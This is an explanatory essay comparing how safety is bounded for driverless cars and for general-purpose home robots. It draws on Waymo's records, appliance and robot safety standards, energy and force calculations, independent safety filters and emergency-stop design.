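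The power cut also exposed a staffing problem with remote help. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Nine assistants can keep up, so a company with 20 has more than enough. If the lights go out and each car asks ten times an hour, the 20 assistants can answer only 2,400 of the 10,000 requests each hour. Remote help works well when cars run into trouble independently, but a storm or blackout causes trouble for all of them at once, and Koopman urges companies to plan staffing for such surges.

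His inference that remote help amounts to an admission is only partly convincing. The companies do accept, in effect, that their cars will meet situations nobody prepared them for. But the four-step argument doesn't require preparing for every situation, and it allows calling a person as a fallback. The use of remote assistants does undermine any claim that the public can tell from the stated domain alone where the car can drive without help.

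### Whether a leaky domain is bounded enough

A defender of the industry can answer that this matters little if the cars hurt fewer people. Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury where the human rate predicts about 58 (95% fewer), and about 180 crashes with any injury where it predicts about 1,020 (82% fewer). Waymo says some doctors call a record like this a public health breakthrough.

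Independent evidence supports the same conclusion, with smaller numbers. IIHS researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

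This is a strong argument, because a crash count over enough miles includes the harm from rare surprises, as does a fair test in sampled homes. A system could be safe on average even if the description of its domain leaves things out.

But the figures apply only to the driving that produced them. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened. All 271.3 million miles come from five areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), so they include nothing from Denver or Tampa. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behavior that hurt nobody, such as passing a school bus while no child was crossing.

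Waymo emphasizes that the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries. Koopman says of lucky escapes that "getting lucky doesn't scale". If the incidents were independent, the same formula that applied to three homes gives an upper limit of about 24% on the share of such incidents that would end in injury, which isn't very reassuring when road workers are standing in the lane.

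So the defender is right about ordinary city streets in those five areas, but the freeway record is still an open problem. A home robot maker could hardly use the argument as it stands, because it lacks a human benchmark and no robot has done an amount of housework comparable to 271 million miles of driving.

### Roads and homes compared

| | Roads | Homes | Easier to bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Published law and standard signs, which police can override | Mostly unwritten, though occupants can set their own | Roads |
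| Mapping | Thousands of miles of street, altered by roadworks | A few rooms, quick to survey but rearranged daily | Homes |
| Speed | Up to freeway speed | Walking pace or slower | Homes |
| Energy | In the moving car | Little in the robot, a lot in what it may carry | Neither |
| Option of stopping | Can block traffic, and is dangerous on a freeway | Usually harmless, unless the robot is holding something | Homes |
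| Who is present | Many strangers, most of them in vehicles or on pavements | A few familiar people, perhaps a toddler, within arm's reach | Neither |
| Range of tasks | One | Whatever the occupants ask for | Roads |
| Repeat visits to one place | Many, spread across a fleet | The same rooms every day | Homes |
| Outside supervision | Permits, police and orders to withdraw | Seldom anyone but the occupants | Roads |
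| Incident reporting | Compulsory crash reports | Reports of dangerous defects | Roads |

Homes are easier to bound than their reputation suggests. A robot that handles 20 requests a day will handle 7,300 in a year, all in the same few rooms. If it keeps bumping into a low shelf in its first week, its maker can permanently correct the map of that home. A Waymo car may not pass a given junction again for days, although other cars in the fleet will, and the company can pool their recordings. Pooling is harder for a home robot's maker, partly because the recordings show the inside of people's homes.

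Slowing a home robot reduces its kinetic energy but not the heat in any water it might be carrying. A two-tonne car at 40 mph has about 320 kilojoules of kinetic energy, roughly 20,000 times the 15 joules of a 30-kilogram robot moving at a metre a second. But 1.2 litres of boiling water hold about as much heat above body temperature as the car has kinetic energy. Most of that heat wouldn't reach anyone's skin, just as most of a car's energy goes into crumpled metal, but it takes very little of either to put a person in hospital.

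People also make homes easier to bound in some ways and harder in others. A home has fewer people than a street, and a robot could learn to recognize each one. But a toddler in a kitchen may be sitting on the robot's foot, whereas a toddler on a pavement is normally metres from moving traffic and holding an adult's hand.

Roads are furthest ahead of homes in supervision. Under new California rules, police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and companies have to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Those officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. When a robot leaves a tea towel on a hob in a private home, there may be no witness, or only a person with dementia.

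Companies must report self-driving car crashes to the federal government, but not the miles driven. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. Of the 736 public-road crashes that IIHS kept in its analysis, only 22% were serious enough that a human driver would probably have called the police. Home robots don't have even this much reporting. US makers of consumer products must tell regulators about defects that could seriously injure people, but no rule makes them publish hours of use or near misses.

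Most of the advantages of homes are physical, while most of those of roads are institutional. Governments could build similar institutions for robots, for instance by requiring makers to report injuries and the hours their robots work. The exception is that driving involves a narrower range of tasks than a general-purpose robot faces in a home, which neither regulation nor mapping will change.

### Agility's claim about scenarios

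In *The Realistic Pathway to Home*, Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit for factories and warehouses, argues that roads are far easier. A car has to stay on the road and can only go forwards, backwards, left and right, it says, while a general-purpose humanoid has to go anywhere people can go and help with the things they do. The company concludes that the number of scenarios to plan and train for is "exponentially higher" for the humanoid. It gives no count, but the claim is specific enough to test.

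The number of possible combinations of joint settings grows exponentially with the number of joints a robot has. A car has roughly two controls, steering and speed, so ten settings for each give 100 combinations. A humanoid with 30 joints and ten settings per joint has 10³⁰.

However, most of those combinations don't matter for safety. A robot with 30 joints can put a mug of tea on the same spot in billions of ways, but whether anyone gets scalded depends mainly on where the tea goes.

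A machine's surroundings create scenarios too, and a car may well face more of these than a home robot. Suppose a busy junction has 20 people and vehicles, each of which might do one of three things in the next few seconds. That makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible futures. Two people in a kitchen, with three options each, make nine. Koopman's list of local oddities that a car has to cope with includes several that involve no unusual movement by the car itself, such as chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, students running across the road to get to class, Halloween, and the "Pittsburgh left", the local custom of turning left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light changes.

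More scenarios don't necessarily mean more danger, because the danger depends on their combined risk. Agility's claim therefore doesn't establish how risky a home robot would be.

The part of the claim about tasks still holds. Evidence that a robot folds towels safely covers very little of what could go wrong when it pours hot soup. If the robot does 200 kinds of task, and each needs its own three million harmless requests to show a harm rate below one in a million, the maker needs 600 million. That is a very large amount of evidence, but it grows only in proportion to the number of tasks. When one task can affect the next, as when the robot wipes a chair with a cloth that still has paint in it, the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Two hundred tasks make 40,000 ordered pairs and eight million sequences of three.

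Agility is therefore right about the machine it describes, a humanoid that will do anything for anyone in any order, but wrong about a robot that does a dozen chores in one flat. Assuring the safety of that robot could easily be a smaller problem than assuring the safety of a driverless taxi in San Francisco. The difference comes from what the maker lets people ask the robot to do and has little to do with homes.

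### Describing roads or managing exposure

The record on roads makes most sense if the domain was always mainly a limit on where and when the cars drive, rather than a description of the world. In November, Waymo dealt with the closed-lane problem by taking its cars off freeways, not by writing a better definition of a closed lane. The interim remedy for flooding was similar, as was keeping the fleet off the streets of four cities during storms.

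A short formula shows why this helps. Divide driving into broad kinds, such as freeways and city streets. If kind *k* makes up a share *s*ₖ of the miles and causes harm at a rate *r*ₖ per mile, the overall rate is

*s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*r*ₙ.

Engineers normally try to reduce *r*ₖ, which requires them to understand what goes wrong. An operator can also reduce *s*ₖ, which only requires knowing the kind of driving in which the problem occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that freeways make up 10% of the miles and are nine times as risky per mile as city streets. If a city mile carries one unit of risk, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Moving every trip onto city streets lowers the average to 1. This makes trips safer if the detours aren't much longer, even if nobody knows why the cars drive into roadworks.

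Such a boundary can be very crude. Lanes closed by road crews are hard to recognize, and Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. Waymo excluded all freeways, which made the check almost trivial because freeways are marked on a map. This kept its cars out of closed freeway lanes, but it also ruled out thousands of miles of safe ones and every freeway trip that would have gone well.

The map is still a precise boundary that passes the statement and check tests, and the crash statistics supply coverage for the streets and cities where the miles were driven. But nobody ever had an account of everything that could happen on those streets. Waymo managed without one by watching what happened and withdrawing quickly, though sometimes only after a regulator insisted.

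That approach requires an operator with unusual control over its machines. Waymo runs its cars as a fleet and collects data from them, and it could take all of them off freeways within days. Riders still reached their destinations, but more slowly. 1X could in principle do something similar with a software update that stops every NEO from touching anything on a stove. But many of its customers will have bought the robot outright, and they would lose a function they paid for, not just get slower service. The robots would also have to recognize the stove in every kitchen, whereas Waymo's cars only had to look up roads on a map.

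## Limiting what the robot can do instead of describing the home

Waymo dealt with closed freeway lanes by limiting where its cars drive. A robot maker can go further and limit the machine itself, as the makers of most hazardous household products do. Shops sell kettles to anyone, and the maker doesn't inspect the buyer's kitchen or ask whether a toddler lives there, because a kettle does only one thing, with a limited amount of water and power.

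Perhaps a home robot could have the same kind of safety case. Its maker would limit how hard the robot can push, where it may go and what it may touch, so the variety of homes would matter as little as it does for a kettle. This action boundary would have to cover far more kinds of harm than a cap on arm speed does.

### Why a kettle needs no description of homes

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes the main safety standards for household appliances. IEC (2020) sets general rules, and a separate document for each type of appliance adds to or changes them. The document for kettles, IEC (2024), also covers coffee-makers, slow cookers and feeding-bottle heaters. It applies to kettles of up to 10 litres and to pressure cookers that work at up to 140 kPa. Within limits like these, engineers can work through a fairly short list of dangers, such as live wires touching the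 water, a handle too hot to hold, or a kettle boiling dry. Hardly any of these dangers depend on which home the appliance is used in.

Kettles scald people, and toddlers pull on their cords. Appliance standards leave some of these risks for others to manage. The European general rules, as reproduced in the standards catalogue Genorma, usually don't cover children playing with an appliance, very young children using it, or young children using it unsupervised. According to the same passage, very vulnerable people may need more than the standard provides.

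So the kettle's maker relies on an adult in the kitchen, who decides when to boil water, checks where the child is, carries the kettle across the room and pours. The maker doesn't need a description of the home because somebody who knows the home makes every decision that depends on it. A robot vacuum cleaner makes a few of those decisions itself, such as where to drive, but it only cleans floors.

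A robot that makes tea takes over decisions an adult would otherwise make, such as when to pour. Even if the kettle is safe and the robot is light and slow, the decision to pour may not be safe. The same applies to using the iron, the hob and the medicine cabinet. A general-purpose robot can produce roughly any effect that the objects around it can produce, and it can control much more energy than its own motion carries. Turning the knob of a gas hob takes a few newtons of force. A 2-kilowatt burner then releases 1.2 million joules in ten minutes, about 80,000 times the kinetic energy of a 30 kg robot walking at one metre per second.

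The kettle precedent therefore holds for Roborock's sock-collecting arm and weakens with every appliance that a robot is able to operate.

### The limits of a machine

Engineers have a standard way to say what a machine is for. ISO 12100, the basic standard for machinery safety, starts every risk assessment by determining the "limits of the machinery":

- **Use limits:** what the machine is for, who will operate it and who else may be near it
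- **Space limits:** how far it moves and how much room people need around it
- **Time limits:** how long the machine and its parts last
- **Other limits:** for example, the materials it handles and the temperatures it works in

Engineers then look for hazards within those limits and reduce the risks in a fixed order. They change the design if they can, add guards or other protection if they can't, and use warnings and instructions only for whatever risk remains.

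Makers can't set these limits however they like, because the risk assessment has to cover both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Intended use is use in line with the instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, such as heating milk in a kettle.

Because makers have to account for foreseeable misuse, they can't restrict a home robot through the manual alone. Suppose the manual forbids asking the robot to hand out medicine, but the robot will fetch a pill box for anyone who asks. People will obviously ask, so the maker has to build the refusal into the machine. With an unrestricted robot, the difficulty is that the intended use is so broad. 1X advertised that NEO could turn any request into something it can do. If that is the intended use, hardly anything counts as misuse, and the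 engineers have to assess everything people might ask of it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, puts these ideas into law. Makers must determine a machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse. If a machine's behaviour will evolve after sale, they must also assess the hazards they can foresee from that evolution. An outside body must assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions.

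The regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's directive on low-voltage equipment. A home robot could plausibly be called either an appliance or a machine, and the standards are divided in much the same way.

### Standards for robots in homes

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), known as ISO 13482, covers "mobile servant robots" that handle objects for people. It applies the method of ISO 12100 to machines that touch the people they serve. It defines a restricted space, which floor markers or limits in the robot's internal map keep the robot from leaving, and a protective stop space, in which the robot stops if a person, pet or protected property enters. It also defines limits on the speed and force of any point on the robot.

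The standard covers robots that serve people "irrespective of age or capability", so a robot maker can't rely on a supervising adult to keep a toddler safe as easily as a kettle maker can. Makers also have to consider wrong decisions by the robot, uncertainty about what it is handling, and people or animals that suddenly move in front of it. Whether a risk is acceptable still depends on the application and intended use, so the maker still has to say what a general-purpose robot is for.

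ISO has been revising the standard for years. Its original proposal, *Robotics*, explains that service robots have divided into many types, each with its own hazards, and that the 2014 edition didn't adequately address the differences. ISO promised requirements for each type. This approach suits a robot waiter or a walking aid, but a general-purpose robot's hazards aren't determined by its type.

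ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft that went out for a vote, is narrower in some ways than the 2014 edition. It leaves cleaning robots to other standards and primarily covers human safety, while the earlier edition also included pets and property when appropriate. It applies to robots with several intended uses if any one of them is within its scope, so it would probably cover a robot that tidies, cooks and fetches. An annex relates its requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

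ISO registered the final draft of the new edition in July 2025 and in June 2026 still listed it as awaiting approval, with the 2014 edition in force. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on an "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. That suggests the new edition is close or has recently appeared, but a webinar title is poor evidence of publication.

The IEC is drafting IEC 63682, a safety standard for household robots. The IEC proposal behind it, *Household and similar electrical appliances*, was meant to cover hand-operated products that manufacturers were turning into more or less autonomous ones. It excluded robots that come under ISO 13482 and left the dangers of each appliance's particular function to the standard for that type of appliance. VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the German listing of the draft, describes the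 draft's subject as the foreseeable hazards of applying robotic technology to household appliances indoors. The deadline for public objections was 15 July 2026.

This works well for an oven that stirs. A robot that irons, boils water and uses a food processor would need the standards for irons, kettles and food processors, which were all written assuming that a person is using the appliance.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the ISO revision avoids the hard part. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety depends on people as well as the machine, because the robot changes what people do, and what they do changes what the robot perceives and does next. He accepts that the standard acknowledges hazards such as wrong autonomous decisions, but says it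 has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise between robot and person. He adds that a standard has to treat some people's behaviour as normal, and that the older adults meant to use these robots have little say in whose behaviour that is.

Lee's complaint seems fair about the balance of the 2024 draft, if not about every clause. The draft has about eight pages on the robot's motion and about one on its decisions, as did the 2014 edition. But it also has a section on verification for nearly every hazard, including autonomous decisions, and a binding annex on how reliably safety functions must work.

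### What limits on mass, speed and force achieve

Standards writers and engineers know most about harm from the robot's own motion, and here physical limits work very well. A robot of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of ½*mv*². If it topples and its centre of mass drops by a height *h*, gravity releases *mgh*. For a 30 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.8 metres up:

| Event | Energy |
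|---|---|
| Moving at 0.5 m/s | 3.75 J |
| Moving at 1 m/s | 15 J |
| Moving at 1.5 m/s | 34 J |
| Falling over | About 235 J |

The fastest speed in the table is the top speed of the household robots covered by IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025), a standard for measuring performance, not safety.

How much of this can a person take? ISO pointed out in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognized data on impact limits existed. Engineers usually turn to ISO/TS 15066, a specification for factory robots that work beside people. (ISO's 2025 standard for industrial robots has absorbed it, as The Robot Report noted.) For a moving robot that hits an adult's chest, the specification allows a peak force of 280 newtons. It treats the chest as a spring that gives a millimetre for every 25 newtons, so the limit corresponds to

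280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules.

The person moves too when the robot hits them, so only part of the robot's energy goes into the chest. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg. The energy transferred is then ½*μv*², where

*μ* = (30 × 40) / (30 + 40) ≈ 17 kg.

That comes to 2.1 joules at 0.5 m/s, slightly over the limit, and 8.6 joules at 1 m/s, more than five times the limit. A rigid 30 kg robot would therefore have to stay below about 0.43 m/s.

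Padding that compresses by a millimetre for every 5 newtons would reduce the robot's peak collision force at 1 m/s from about 650 newtons to about 270, just inside the limit. The padding has to be thick enough to compress by more than 5 centimetres. 1X made NEO soft for this reason, and the reduction in force doesn't depend on the layout of the room or what is in the cupboards.

Whether the limits are enough depends on who is in the room, because they are for adult workers and make no allowance for a moving robot striking the face or skull. A two-year-old's head is about level with an adult-sized robot's hanging hands. In *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, Ulanoff (2026) described a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest, and argued for keeping such robots away from people until they are safe. A limit on walking speed doesn't limit how fast a leg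 swings, so the maker has to cap the speed of every part of the body.

Falls are worse, because the 235 joules are about 150 times the chest limit, though a person underneath would absorb only some of that energy. If the robot topples like a rigid pole 1.6 metres long, its head reaches the floor at nearly 7 metres a second, however slowly it was walking. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International ranks stability as the top safety concern for humanoids, and writes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no current standard fully addresses the risks of machines that have to keep their balance.

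Wheels help because a robot on a wide base has to be tipped before it falls. Tipping a 30 kg robot sideways takes at least 27 joules if its base is half a metre wide and its centre of mass is 0.3 metres up, but only 11 if its centre of mass is 0.8 metres up. A two-legged robot can fall without a push if its balance controller fails, so switching it off may not make it safe.

The robot's load adds energy that can't be calculated from the robot's own weight and speed. A 5 kg casserole dish that slips from a gripper at worktop height hits the floor with about 44 joules of energy, even if the arm was hardly moving.

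### Harm that needs almost no force

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a care-home resident in 2036 who tells a robot to run a bath, "nice and toasty". The robot has to turn a tap, which takes a few newtons, and it needn't touch the resident or move quickly. But water at 60 °C, an ordinary temperature for a hot-water tank, can cause a deep burn in about five seconds, and an old person may not be able to climb out. This could happen while the robot stayed far within every limit on mass, speed and force.

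Other harms get past those limits just as easily:

- **Fire:** The robot sets a pile of folded laundry on a hob that somebody left on.
- **Chemicals:** It pours bleach into a toilet that already contains an acidic limescale remover, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas.
- **Food:** It stirs honey into a baby's porridge. Honey can carry bacterial spores that cause botulism in babies under a year old, and a teaspoonful weighs about 7 grams.

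These are contextual hazards, which have not been the main focus of research on humanoids. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, where recent work deals with avoiding or softening collisions and coping with falls and faulty hardware.

Limiting the home's appliances instead of the robot can close some of these gaps. A mixing valve that caps bath water at 48 °C, as England's building regulations require in new homes, protects residents from their own mistakes as well as the robot's. A hob that switches itself off when there is no pan on it would prevent many fires, and a lock on the medicine cabinet keeps out robots as well as small children. Like a limit on the robot's arm, these measures are easy to state and check, and the robot's maker could require them as a condition of sale. As with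 the kettle, nobody needs to foresee the particular accident. No such device exists for the porridge, though, and a household with an old boiler and a gas hob may not want to replace them for a robot.

### Barring rooms, objects, tasks and people

The remaining restrictions limit what the robot may do. They differ mostly in what information the robot needs to obey them.

| Restriction | What the robot has to know | What can still get through |
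|---|---|---|
| Barred rooms | Its position on a map | Dangerous things that people carry into other rooms |
| Barred objects | What an object is | Objects that are hidden or that it misidentifies |
| Barred tasks | What a request will lead to | Harmless wording with a dangerous result |
| Authorized users | Who is giving the instruction | Bad requests from the owner |

Barring the robot from a room is the most dependable of these limits, and it resembles keeping taxis off freeways. ISO 13482 already provides for it, and a robot can check its position on a map without understanding anything it sees. Keeping the robot out of the kitchen prevents it from leaving laundry on the hob, but also from clearing the kitchen table. The robot may still encounter hazards elsewhere, such as a cup of hot coffee on the arm of the sofa.

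Some makers do bar their robots from handling certain objects. When 1X launched NEO in October 2025, it said that the robot would not handle hot, heavy or sharp things, and that owners could set no-go zones for its remote operators. The object rule is sensible and excludes the bread knife and the pan on the kitchen table, but heat, weight and sharpness each need a different check.

Weight is the easiest limit to enforce because the arm can measure it. Heat is harder because an infrared camera can miss it. A vacuum flask is cool outside but may hold coffee at 90 °C, and polished steel emits little infrared radiation, so a hot pan can look much cooler than it is. The robot has to recognize sharp objects by sight, and even one that can identify every knife in the drawer may put its hand or a dish onto broken glass hidden under the suds.

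Any exclusion that depends on recognizing an object brings back a smaller version of the problem of description. To bar knives, the maker has to describe them as they appear in homes, including when they are wet, half under a tea towel, or in a child's fist. Recognition errors also add up across a fleet. Suppose one request in fifty involves a barred object and the robot fails to recognize the object in 1% of those cases. At 20 requests a day, a home produces about 146 such requests a year, and in one or two of them the robot picks up something it shouldn't. Across 10,000 homes, this happens about 14,600 times a year. Most of these errors would do no harm, but the maker can't claim that the robot never handles knives.

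Tasks are harder to prohibit than objects because people describe them loosely. A robot can refuse "give Dad his tablets", but if someone asks it to take the little white dish on the dresser to Dad, it has to recognize that this is the same task. Refusing any request that might involve medicine would prevent it from tidying most bedside tables.

Restricting who may give the robot orders addresses a different danger, that of bad instructions. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has a section on preventing unauthorized use, and a robot that ignores a four-year-old's instructions avoids many absurd ones. But the restriction doesn't protect a four-year-old standing nearby when a parent asks for soup. It also helps little when the authorized user has dementia, which may be the reason the family bought the robot.

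### An independent check on the learned model

These restrictions are more useful if the learned model can't override them, so engineers put some of them in a separate safety filter, which checks each command before it reaches the motors and blocks or changes it if it breaks a rule. The filter can be much simpler than the model. If its rule is that no joint may exceed a certain speed, for example, engineers can test it with ordinary methods, and the maker can replace the model without redoing that part of the safety case.

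A filter's independence is easy to overestimate when its rules concern meaning instead of motion. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 requests and the filter misses one dangerous action in 100. If the two fail independently, one dangerous action in 100,000 requests gets through. But a filter that has to spot a child behind a chair needs the same cameras as the model, and a child whom neither can see defeats both. Reliability engineers call this a common cause, and they allow for it with a fraction *β* of failures that hit both parts together. The rate is then

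*p* × (*β* + (1 − *β*) × *q*),

where *p* is how often the model proposes something dangerous and *q* is how often the filter misses independently. If only a tenth of the failures are shared, the result is about one in 9,200, nearly eleven times worse than independence would give. Improving the filter further would hardly help, because shared failures already account for most of the total.

This is why Zhu and colleagues' simulated runs, in which a second model checked GPT-6 Astra and no harm occurred, are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. They don't show how often both models would misread the same cluttered worktop.

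Rachman and colleagues illustrate how many mistakes a filter has to catch. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. A filter that caught 99% of them would still let one through every day. Most mistaken movements are harmless, so the maker would want to know which ones the filter misses.

### What the restrictions cost

Lee's main objection to tighter limits is that they defeat the purpose of the product. He says a robot that is safe only in standardized rooms with healthy adults "is not really a domestic humanoid at all". Homes normally have children, visitors, pets and clutter, and people want a humanoid because it can cope with them.

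He is right about limits on who may be present. A maker that excluded children and frail people would lose a large part of its market, and households would not send grandchildren away while the robot vacuumed. Limits on tasks are more practical. Weave's Isaac 1 works around children and clutter, but because it does only a short list of chores, its design does not have to account for bleach.

How much a maker gives up depends on how the danger is spread across requests. Here is an invented example:

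| Kind of request | Share of requests | Harms per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up clothes and toys | 30% | 0.1 |
| Laundry and beds | 20% | 0.2 |
| Clearing tables | 25% | 2 |
| Cooking and hot drinks | 15% | 20 |
| Medicine, feeding and bathing | 10% | 50 |

A robot that accepts every request causes about 8.6 harms per million requests. One that refuses the last two kinds of request still does three-quarters of what people ask and causes about 0.8 per million. If it also refuses to clear tables, the rate falls to about 0.14, but it does only half of what people ask. The first restriction is clearly worthwhile, while the second depends on how much one values the extra safety over the lost help. If real homes are anything like this, it makes sense to start with the dull chores, which is probably part of why companies are starting there.

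Restriction works worst for the older adults whom Lee wants on the standards committees. A young couple who want a robot mainly to fold laundry lose little. Medicine, meals and bathing make up a tenth of the requests in the table, but they may be the whole reason someone who can no longer manage alone wants a robot.

Limiting what the robot can do may not make residents safer. If the robot won't touch hot drinks, an 85-year-old who wants tea will carry the kettle herself, and if she scalds herself, the accident won't appear in the robot's record. To find out whether the rule helps her, the maker would have to compare the robot's accident rate with that of people her age doing the same job, and there is still no good figure for their accidents per cup of tea.

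## Recognizing the unforeseen and falling back safely

Restrictions on the robot leave gaps because a maker can only bar the rooms, objects and tasks that somebody thought of. A defender of home robots can answer that the boundary doesn't have to be complete if the robot notices when it has left the conditions its makers planned for and then does something safe. An unforeseen situation would then leave the occupant with an unfinished chore at worst.

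This answer depends on recognizing the trouble and reaching a safe state, the last two steps of the four-step argument. Either step can fail even when the other works, as Waymo's cases of closed lanes and a flooded road showed.

### The domain a model really has

It is easy to recognize when most machines have left the conditions they were designed for, for reasons Ryan and McDermid give in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* Engineers design the parts for a stated range of conditions, simple sensors can show when the machine leaves that range, and a human operator understands the conditions in much the same way as the designers did.

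They argue that none of this carries over to a learned model. People describe a domain in terms such as rain, rugs and glassware, but the model works on arrays of numbers, and the inputs it handles well may not match any of those terms. One of their examples is a network that labelled street art on the side of a building as a bus. Another is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software kept changing its classification of her and lost track of where she was heading. They add that fog, which is hard for people, won't necessarily be hard for a model in the same way.

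So a robot has a written domain and an effective one, and they overlap only in part:

| | The model copes | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the written domain** | Normal service | The check finds nothing wrong, and the robot carries on |
| **Outside the written domain** | The robot stops for no good reason | The robot stops in time |

A check built from the written description can't help with cases in the top right-hand cell, such as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. Ryan and McDermid think that tightening the description, testing more unusual cases and adding training data will at best close a few more gaps, and may give engineers false confidence.

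They propose testing the model instead. Engineers would use the written domain to design and train it, then test the finished model to find out where it works. For each gap, they would first check whether another part of the system could make it harmless, and retrain the model only if the gap was serious and no other part could. A maker might photograph one saucepan on a thousand worktops, find that the model fails to detect it against brushed steel, and have the robot feel for the handle before lifting.

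The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible interrogation is, since somebody has to translate the model's internal workings into terms a safety engineer can use. Each update to the model may also move the gaps. Probing finds gaps only where somebody probes, so it has the same problem with cords and pitchers as any other test.

Researchers also build detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs directly. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that measures how far the model's internal state is from the states its training data produced, so it needs no examples of failure. The researchers score detectors on how early they warn as well as how often they are right, which makes sense because a robot that is already pouring has little time to stop. But these methods detect novelty, so they can miss dangers in a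 kitchen where everything is familiar.

### What a camera can't register

Tsai and colleagues ask what a robot needs to know to hand someone a glass. To complete the task, it needs the glass's position and shape, which a colour camera, a depth camera and sensors in its joints can probably supply. To do it safely, it may also need to know that the glass has just come out of a hot dishwasher. A hot glass looks almost identical to a cold one, and the robot has handled hundreds of glasses, so a novelty detector will give no warning.

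Temperature is one such property, and Tsai and colleagues also list voltage, contamination, sharpness and friction. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell can't tell that milk has spoiled. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, the simulator can track temperature, but the robots receive only colour images, depth and the state of their own bodies.

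A thermometer in the fingertips would deal with the glass. Adding sensors is worthwhile, but each one measures a property an engineer already had in mind, so it widens the set of foreseen dangers without helping much with unforeseen ones.

Extra sensors help less with the half-rinsed cloth, because the problem depends on what happened earlier. The robot's log may record that it rinsed the cloth, but Tsai and colleagues insist on separating three things that are easily confused in a log: the robot tried to clean the cloth, it finished the cleaning step, and the cloth is clean. They would have the robot attach a restriction to that particular cloth and remove the restriction only when there is fresh evidence about the same cloth or an authorized person changes the rule.

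This avoids the problem because the robot only has to recognize that it has no proof of cleanliness, rather than recognize paint. It could likewise assume that any glass from a dishwasher is hot for the next half hour.

However, this approach requires someone to decide which events create a restriction. Wiping up paint is an obvious one, but a robot that demanded proof about everything it touched would be like McCarthy's traveller, who can never confirm enough about the rowboat to use it. So the burden of proof can be reversed only for kinds of danger that people have anticipated in general terms, even if they didn't foresee the particular cloth.

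### Why stopping can hurt someone

Suppose the robot does recognize the danger. The obvious response is to stop, and for most machines that is right. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of doing it, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, summarizes. The right-hand column applies them to a robot holding a hot pan:

| Stop | What happens | With a hot pan in the gripper |
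|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Power goes off at once | The arm may sag or let go |
| Category 1 | The machine brakes, then power goes off | The arm stops smoothly, then may sag or let go |
| Category 2 | The machine brakes and keeps its power | The pan stays where it is, perhaps above a child |

The standard generally requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, except where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard. A home robot would often need this exception when its hands are full. A two-legged robot would need it even with empty hands, because stopping mid-stride can make it fall.

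Braking can cause harm by spilling a liquid the robot is carrying. Tsai and colleagues' figures for a water-carrying arm come from *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026). Hynninen and Kyrki filled a cylinder 8 centimetres across with water to a depth of 10 centimetres and had a seven-jointed arm swing it along a curved path. They triggered an emergency stop after two-thirds of a second, when the arm was close to its top speed of about half a metre a second. They compared two controllers that both penalized jerky movement. Only one included a model of how the water would slosh, with a 5-degree limit on the water's tilt.

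| Controller | Time to stop | Greatest tilt of the water |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the liquid | 0.73 s | 22.3° |
| Correct model | 0.87 s | 5.3° |
| Model parameter 50% too high | 0.86 s | 8.1° |
| Model parameter 50% too low | 0.99 s | 1.8° |

Without the model, the water climbed 16 millimetres up the side and spilled. The spill-free stop took 0.14 seconds longer. If the arm slowed evenly in both cases, it travelled about 3 or 4 centimetres further, which is well worth it to avoid a spill unless a hand is 2 centimetres away. The last two rows are also encouraging. In those tests, Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately gave the controller a wrong description of the liquid, and even a large error did much less damage than having no model.

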